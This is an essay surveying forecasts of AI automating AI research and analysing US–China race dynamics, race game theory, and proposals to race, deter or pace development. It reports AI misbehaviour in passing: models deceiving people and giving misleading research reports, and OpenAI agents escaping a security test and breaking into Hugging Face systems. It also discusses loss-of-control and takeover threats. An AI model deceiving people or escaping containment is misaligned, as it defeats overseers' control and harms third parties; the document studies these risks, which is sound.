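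A second new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo got similar dates from revenue, uplift and time horizons, and took this as a reason for more confidence. But the same person chose the assumptions behind all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

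In August their medians for an automated coder were more than two years apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic led them to revise their forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, for which Lifland's median had been 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028.

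Lifland and colleagues worked from METR's estimates that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure they use. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

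Lifland and colleagues first kept only the simulated futures in which AI had this effect by November 2026. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predictions moved later. The result needs caution, because a model that assigned the present such a low probability may also predict the future poorly. They investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

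Simpler extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extends Anthropic's figures for research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, and gives late 2027. Another extends the self-reported gains in research labour and gives mid-2028. None allows for automation speeding up progress further, so the actual date could be earlier. But several of the inputs come from one company, cover a year or less and rely on the staff's own estimates. If AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli calculated, the figure of 1.7 would fall below about 1.45, which would weaken the case for 2027.

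The group also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Its dates are estimates of how soon AI could reach each milestone, so they cannot show that a government has to race. Lifland and colleagues conclude that companies should pause or substantially slow down. They add that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model.

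### How the predictions for 2026 turned out

The AI 2027 scenario is detailed enough to check against events, and its authors have done so several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule. In August the AI Futures Project raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

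The scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. The authors' biggest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI, though they suspect they chose a bad survey to measure it. They had also expected the leading American company to be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees by now. They judge that OpenAI and Anthropic don't meet this standard, partly because neither is secure against its own AI agents.

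The scenario's predictions about China have had mixed results. The gap between the best American and Chinese models was about seven months in August, close to the predicted six. The forecasters still consider 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power, though they have little data on it. But they have seen no sign that Beijing has merged its AI companies into a national project or made acquiring chips an overriding priority. The argument for racing requires both that China is close behind and that its government is racing too, and so far the scenario has done well on the first prediction and badly on the second.

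In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario, after months in which most measures had lagged behind it. The two assessments measure different things, since the earlier grades combined many published indicators, while the new one relies on METR's judgement about a single company. Lifland and colleagues also grade their own work, although publishing a score of 65% suggests that they are not trying hard to make themselves look good.

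### The companies' own dates

Jack Clark puts the chance of full recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In May 2026 he described to Axios a system that people could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and that would do so completely autonomously.

A month later, Clark and Marina Favaro thought it more likely that people would keep choosing the directions. Both predictions could be right, because Clark's forecast is about what an AI system could do if asked. A company might have such a system and still keep people in charge, because it does not trust the system or because people improve the result. Clark did not publish a calculation behind the 60%. He has seen more internal evidence than most forecasters, but his company benefits when people believe its technology is this powerful, and Axios described the announcement as partly a positioning play.

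OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company may set goals that it expects to miss. An intern is also a much easier target than a superhuman AI researcher, since interns work under supervision and aren't expected to choose the research agenda.

The September deadline for OpenAI's first target has passed, and whether the company met it depends on what one expects of an intern. Its agents helped to train and evaluate new models, which many interns don't do. But GPT-6, released that month, still failed some of the company's research debugging problems. The second target matters more to the argument about racing, and progress on supervised work is weak evidence about whether AI will need supervision in March 2028.

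### What AI researchers told interviewers

People outside the small forecasting community are less willing to name a year. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from technology firms, a startup and nonprofits.

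Seventeen researchers described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more of AI research. They disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, so they may know more, but they also chose to work at companies that expect rapid progress.

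Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This doesn't show that most AI researchers agree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only about one in seven took part, and those who worry about the subject were probably more likely to accept. They recruited seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through personal recommendations and an AI safety training programme.

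The interviews also used a broad definition of automated AI research that included any system able to contribute meaningfully to developing leading models. AI already met that standard by late 2026. The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of when AI research will be automated.

One of its findings is relevant to the worry that a company could automate its research unnoticed. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Those who expected internal use mainly argued that selling such a model would help competitors, while those who expected a release pointed to the companies' need for revenue.

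### Forecasters who expect slower progress

Sceptics and believers disagree less about the next two years than their median dates suggest. In a November 2026 discussion (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil considers a slow path most likely, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, but takes a fast one seriously. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo both thought a 20% chance was enough to require a plan.

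The forecasts spread out once they are sorted by event:

| Event | Forecaster | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Months-long research projects | Chan and colleagues | By mid-2028 |
| Automated coder | Lifland and colleagues (August) | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Target of March 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues (November) | 2027 |
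| Full recursive self-improvement | Clark | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI better than top experts at nearly everything | Lifland and colleagues (November) | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Full automation | Erdil | Median of 2040 |

Much of the disagreement is about how far faster AI research would speed up progress in other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is accelerating but points out that METR's study covers only that field. In the AI Futures Project's model, superintelligence is another milestone of AI research, so evidence of faster AI research moves its forecast of superintelligence earlier. Tadepalli finds it plausible that fuzzy tasks outside AI research will hold up progress, but has not settled on a view. If they do, the result would be the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely in the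 near term.

Members of the AI Futures Project have also given reasons for delay. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which would slow progress before any gains from automation. In August, Lifland added that data might run short and that models may not be able to make up the shortage by generating their own. Brendan Halstead suggested that models' trustworthiness and sound judgement might improve more slowly than their technical skill and so become the bottleneck. The misleading research reports that Owen and Bye received from two models are an example of this problem.

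Other people moved their forecasts earlier after METR's study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many people who remained sceptical. The revised forecasts add weak evidence for an early date, because one study prompted most of them.

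People who expected fast progress have so far made more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

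That is a delay of up to three times the predicted wait. Applying it to Clark's forecast would put full recursive self-improvement between the end of 2028 and early 2034. Todd's comparison covers too short a period to show that the pattern holds for longer forecasts, and it includes no event as large as replacing a company's entire research staff.

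## Models of an AI race and of how long a lead lasts

If AI takes over most AI research in 2027 or 2028 and progress then accelerates, even a small lead at that point might matter a lot. The argument for racing assumes that the front-runner will gain a large and lasting lead, but an acceleration could easily make a lead much larger without making it last any longer.

### A six-month lead

Suppose two countries are making AI progress at the same steady pace, and one is six months ahead. The leader passes a threshold at which AI takes over its research, and its progress becomes ten times faster. The rival reaches the same threshold six months later. By then the gap between them has grown from six months of progress at the old pace to five years. That is roughly the difference between the models of 2021, before ChatGPT, and those of 2026.

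If the rival now speeds up tenfold as well, the gap in capability stops growing. The rival still reaches every level of capability six months after the leader, but those six months cover ten times as much progress as before.

Copying reduces the lead on both measures. If the rival can copy each advance after four months, the calendar lead is at most four months, and the gap is at most 40 months of progress at the old pace.

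The gap also shrinks if the acceleration doesn't last. If the leader returns to its old pace after six months, just as the rival begins the same burst, then six months later the leader is again ahead by only six months of progress at the old pace. If both countries reach the same ceiling, the gap disappears. If the pace keeps rising, the gap keeps growing. In the earlier example with r at 1.5 and a rival six months behind, the leader's software is about three times as efficient as the rival's when the rival starts to accelerate, and about 70 times as efficient after 17 months.

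How much such a gap matters depends on what the leader can do with it. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a LessWrong essay, traces the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". In the example, the leader has four or six months to turn better models into weapons, defences or a way of stopping its rival. After that, the rival has the same models, although the leader has better ones. A permanent five-year gap could still be decisive if each extra year of progress kept adding military power, but it would matter much less if both sides could already deter each other. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, rejects the idea of a contest with a single victor and argues that neither country can achieve true dominance.

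### Why a lead might grow

The main reason to expect a lead to compound is that automation makes chips more valuable. In the equation from Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli used, ten times the compute with a fixed human staff makes software progress about 2.8 times (10^0.45) as fast. If AI does all the research, ten times the compute can also run ten times as many automated researchers, and progress becomes ten times as fast.

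The exponents are assumptions, and the faster country would reach the harder-to-find ideas sooner. But the calculation shows how a chip advantage that gives a modest lead today could give a much larger one after automation.

America's advantage in compute has so far produced a smaller lead than one might expect. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and that this should give it a lead of one to two years. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the gap between the two countries' best models was about seven months. The essay argues that there is no good evidence that Chinese companies use compute more efficiently, and that most advances in method spread quickly from one country to the other or are stolen. Comparing the expected lead with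 the estimated gap is crude, because nobody knows exactly how either country divides its chips, but it suggests that copying has offset much of the American advantage.

### How followers catch up

A follower can copy a leader in several ways, and an acceleration would affect each of them differently.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so it usually starts when a company releases the model. But companies may keep their best research models to themselves, as many of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected. If a company held back each model for three months and a rival then needed four months to distil it, the rival would be seven months behind. If progress were ten times as fast as before, those seven months would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. Holding back a model therefore lengthens a company's lead, but the company forgoes the revenue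 from releasing it sooner.

A rival could steal a model before its release. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that even the Manhattan Project, the secret American atomic bomb programme, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They also expect extreme security to deter talented researchers and concentrate the work in places that are easier to attack. The AI Futures Project judges that OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet secure even against criminal gangs. However, a thief with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies of a stolen model, so theft would close the gap in model quality faster than the gap in the size of the automated workforce.

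Published ideas are easier to obtain but harder to use, as Claude Fable 5's trouble with a published training method suggests. This is weak evidence about Chinese laboratories, because their researchers have much more experience building models. Many of the best Chinese models are also free to download, so other countries may not be much further behind than China.

All of these delays date from when people did most of the research. If a follower's delay consists mainly of waiting for releases and training new models, it might stay at seven months even when each month brings ten times as much progress, which would leave the follower further behind. But followers would also have AIs doing research, and these might copy faster than people do. We cannot tell from the historical gap which effect would be larger.

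Slow deployment also limits a lead, because an army gains nothing from a model until it uses the model. Chan and colleagues note that even AI far better than people might not greatly speed up overall technological progress, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Katzke and Futerman draw on research into earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, to argue that a state can remain competitive without being at the frontier. The Astral Codex Ten essay adds that China is better at manufacturing and building infrastructure, so it might get more out of a weaker model. These arguments rest on history and current industry rather than on measurements of how quickly armies adopt AI. Cyberattacks are the clearest exception to slow deployment, because an attacker can use a better model almost at once. Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as an area where a modest lead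 could become decisive.

### Trading safety for speed

Economists and philosophers have also built formal models of races, mostly to find out when competitors neglect safety. The best known comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which chance determines, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

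score = capability − safety

The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

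Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose if every team responded rationally to the others. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if capability varies over a range twice as wide as safety does. The figures illustrate the model and are not estimates of any real risk.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
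|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's progress, including their own, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners.

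The model also gives some support to the case for a long American lead. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions, and one a full point ahead takes all of them. But halving the enmity has the same effect on safety as doubling the lead, so a policy that widened the lead while making the rivals more hostile could leave safety no higher than before.

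In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that information about capabilities can lower or raise risk, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. By that result, if advocates of racing are right that a slight lead will be decisive, the race they describe is especially dangerous.

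*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect the outcome to have negative value. American companies race one another as well as China, so a longer lead over China would leave the competition among them in place.

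The trailing side can be the more reckless one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. In their model, a state cuts corners on safety if it is close behind and very hostile, but waits until it has caught up if it is far behind or only moderately hostile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also supports the idea that trailing can lead to recklessness, though a simplified game is weak evidence of how governments would behave.

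### When rivals can respond to each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the better firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

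The outcome depends on how that risk, measured as an average rate of disaster in an all-out race, compares with what firms gain from speed. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α (alpha) the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β (beta) the rate at which that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** racing is stable, and permanent pacing is not.
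- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **Above (1 − g)α:** pacing is stable, and all-out racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the risk is smaller than that, the two firms together do better by racing. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the risk is greater than that, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, although governments want more than profit.

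Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide a new model until it deploys it can cheat and build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay between building and deploying a model is short enough. Information about rivals therefore helps here, whereas it increased the danger in the 2013 model. The results differ because these firms can respond to each other's choices, and so can reward restraint and punish cheating, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose only once.

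More transparency can still make the outcome worse. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops can never restart. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or strongly doubt that the rival is rational, they can end up racing until disaster is certain. If they have moderate trust in each other's rationality, somewhat faster detection can make the outcome worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Much faster detection restores the incentive to stop early.

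These models show which actions the incentives favour, and their results depend on the payoffs the modellers chose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges two simplifications common in this literature. It assumes two identical players, although a real race might include many companies and smaller states, and it fixes the pace of safety research instead of letting players invest in it.

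### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of the argument for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. But they argue that if both are true, a race is too dangerous to be worth starting.

One danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the leader's project finishes. If the rival's spies can steal the research, it can keep up and need not attack, but then the leader gains no lasting advantage. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this dilemma and reject them all. The rival might not know what is at stake, but then the leader has no need to race. The leader might keep its project secret, but one that large would be very hard to hide. Or the rival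 might believe it can still win, but then the race is close and leaves no time for caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

Another danger is losing control of the AI. Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in capability. Such a jump would also leave the least time to develop methods of control. The last danger is that the few people who controlled a system that could defeat any foreign army would have the same advantage over their own country.

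Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Their printed payoffs mistakenly swap two numbers, giving 2 to a state that holds back while its rival races and 0 to the rival. The corrected payoffs for each state are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone.

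Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Restraint is then worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

The conclusion depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival. If it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence would be enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and finds that both countries end up sabotaging each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium.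 Which model applies depends on how governments rate their chances of controlling superintelligence and of surviving the attempt to build it first.

There are two reasons to doubt that the trap argument fully holds. First, governments act on the dangers they believe in, and a leader who thinks loss of control is science fiction will expect to gain much more from winning alone. Second, the claim that nobody needs to race against an unaware rival assumes that states seek only security. A government that wanted supremacy might race hardest while its rival was unaware.

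The third problem is specific to recursive self-improvement. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to recognise a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres, but in a software-driven acceleration a company would make more progress with the chips it already has, in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. They concede that smaller training runs would make an agreement harder to verify.

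Their argument is therefore strongest against an open bid for decisive superiority. It is weaker against a general effort to stay ahead in technology, which they say need not involve a race to superintelligence.

### How a short timeline cuts both ways

A current lead matters more the sooner AI reaches the threshold for recursive self-improvement. If that happens in 2027, a country that is six months ahead today will probably still be ahead, and the acceleration could multiply its lead. If it happens in 2035, a rival has years to catch up first. This is why people who expect an early date often want to protect the lead immediately.

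An early date also leaves less time to make AI safe and to negotiate. In the example, safety researchers working at the old pace would make six months of progress while the models they study advance by five years' worth. AI could speed up safety research too, as Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers suggest, but treaties and inspections depend on people and institutions that AI cannot easily speed up. Fudenberg and Koh's limits both contain the factor 1 − g, which grows if development speeds up and safety research does not. Companies would then slow down voluntarily only at a higher level of risk, although the risk would probably also rise faster.

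A lead can give a country time to pause. A country six months ahead could stop at the threshold for almost six months and still cross it first. This is the best reason for a cautious government to want a lead, but the lead helps in this way only if the leader actually stops. For each month it waited, it would give up ten months of progress at the old pace, and it would be most tempted to continue if it thought its rival was close or was about to steal its models.

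### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, offer a way to sort strategies by their assumptions. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), they ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged" (powerful but limited and uneven), whether followers can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The possible answers to these three questions combine to give eight worlds.

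| AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls to the limit, manage shared risks with China |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and pace development so that safety keeps up |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier while strengthening defences |
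| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences, or consider holding back |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily and spread American systems abroad |
| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and broad prosperity |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | Compete on adoption; export controls help less and may backfire |
| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Compete on adoption, as with earlier technologies such as 5G |

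The full argument for racing fits only the world in the first row. That world would have a one in eight chance if the answers were independent coin tosses, but they influence one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, and they note that American export controls can make catching up harder. They recommend choosing the most likely world as a base case, then checking how badly each policy would fail in the others. By that test, policies that suit several worlds, such as protecting models from theft, are safer than an all-out national project.

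The division between easy and hard copying is less clear than the table implies. A four-month delay makes copying look easy at today's pace, but if research runs ten times faster, the same delay leaves a gap equal to 40 months of progress at today's pace. Sullivan and Feldman recognise this problem, since they think even a short period behind a superintelligent rival would be dangerous. They also suggest that if superintelligence comes within reach, the main question should no longer be whether AI will get that far, but whether the result is beneficial or dangerous. A country that was first to build an AI it could not control would gain nothing from its lead.

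## Proposals to race, to deter and to slow down

Many people expect AI to take over AI research within a few years, but they draw different conclusions about what governments and companies should do. Some want the United States to race, some want rival states to deter one another by threatening sabotage, and some want companies to slow down. They disagree mainly about how a rival would react and how long it takes to make advanced AI safe.

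### Racing for a healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Companies were increasing the compute in their largest training runs about threefold a year, and better methods made training about three times more efficient each year. Together, these increased effective compute roughly tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner extended the trend and found it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might make ten years of progress in methods within a year. He expected superintelligence by the end of the decade.

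Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that China could catch up by stealing American research, so he wanted AI companies to guard their secrets far better. He also expected the US government to take charge of the research by 2027 or 2028, in an arrangement more like the Pentagon's dealings with its contractors than outright nationalisation.

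In his view, a lead of one or two years would also make the project safer, because the country could spend some of that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. A lead of one or two months would be too short for that.

His technical forecast has held up well so far. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a more demanding milestone than the one he set for that year. His warning about security has also held up, since the same group rates the leading companies' defences poorly.

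His predictions about politics and about how far ahead the leading companies would stay have been less accurate so far. By December 2026 the US government had a voluntary agreement with the companies but no project of its own, though his deadline for one has not passed. He also expected other developers to struggle once the leading companies stopped publishing their methods, but in August the best Chinese models were only about seven months behind.

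The plan makes the world safer only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. A government that believes its survival depends on winning will find it hard to stop. Aschenbrenner answers that a single government project could choose to wait, whereas competing companies cannot. Once its lead was secure, the United States could also offer China a share of the benefits and promise to respect its sovereignty. But by then China could no longer enforce the deal, so its leaders might prefer to stop the American project while they still could.

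The case for racing remains influential. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that America must win the AI race and urged export controls to preserve its advantages. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Leavy (2026) objected in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that it would help China.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) considers how rival states might react to a plan like Aschenbrenner's. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens every other state, whether or not it keeps control of the AI. Rivals will therefore try to stop it, and AI projects are easy to damage. A rival could start by spying, then secretly sabotage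 training runs, then attack power supplies or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb data centres. If every government knows this, they argue, none will try to dominate the others.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think a rough version of this deterrence already exists. To make it more stable, they want governments to make clear which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and accept some inspection. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states. Their argument for deterrence depends on governments recognising when a rival is about to hand its AI research over to AI, not on a particular date.

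Deterrence fails if the rival doesn't notice a bid for dominance in time. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has a 70% chance of detecting the bid and that sabotage then works 70% of the time. Even though each step would probably work, the rival would stop the bid only 49% of the time. A government that expects to gain lasting dominance might accept those odds.

Rivals would likely struggle to detect a bid for dominance because automation is gradual. Even during Anthropic's rapid automation in 2026, there was no single day when ordinary research became such a bid. A rival that acts early would be attacking what looks like a normal business, but if it waits until it is certain, it may act too late.

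The threat could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see, but carrying out this threat means striking first, on intelligence that may be wrong, against buildings in a country with nuclear weapons. Sabotage may only delay the project, so the rival may have to strike again. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people.

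A defender can reply that states already have spies and hackers, so the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts the strategy. Sabotaging a training run is also much less dangerous than bombing a building. These are good reasons to manage the danger openly, and Chan and colleagues recommend that countries clarify whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research. They are weaker reasons to rely on deterrence for safety, because deterrence that works for years could still end in dominance or war if it fails once.

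### A pause that depends on everyone else

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that by 2027 AI might handle tasks that take a person weeks, and that full recursive self-improvement could come before most institutions were ready. It argued that more time would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic therefore said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

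Meeting that condition would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic points out that a single company could stop immediately, but thinks this would mainly change which company was ahead.

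Until a checking system exists, the promise requires nothing of Anthropic. The company responded by promising research on verification. Soon afterwards, in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

### Amodei's three steps

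By September Dario Amodei no longer thought it was enough to wait for such a system. He had written in a June essay that transparency laws and export controls were not enough but had seemed to be all that was possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further and called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI progress had accelerated since the summer. The second was a serious accident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

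He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Companies admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside the company with about the same access as its staff. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.
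3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing, as he uses the term, means slowing development rather than halting it. He argues that a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the faults that matter now. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can use them to study how such faults arise. He thinks an extra year or two for this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

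That estimate is the least supported part of the argument. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts much of the same forecast but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely.

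### What a waiting period would buy

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines five principles for American law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The law would require embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. The government could block any release or internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

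Under the speed limit, the most specific of these ideas, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

The rule would set a legal minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Even if training took no time, at most four generations a year could help build their successors with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait.

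But research continues during the wait, because the previous model can keep working. Lifland estimated the rule's effect with the AI Futures Project's model, assuming the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In the model, the rule delayed a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. Lifland calls the coverage assumption generous, since a rule about significantly more capable models might let a company advance in many small steps.

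Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. Lifland calculates that if the company kept to it throughout takeoff, the same two milestones would come about two and four weeks later, respectively. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, that delay slows progress by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

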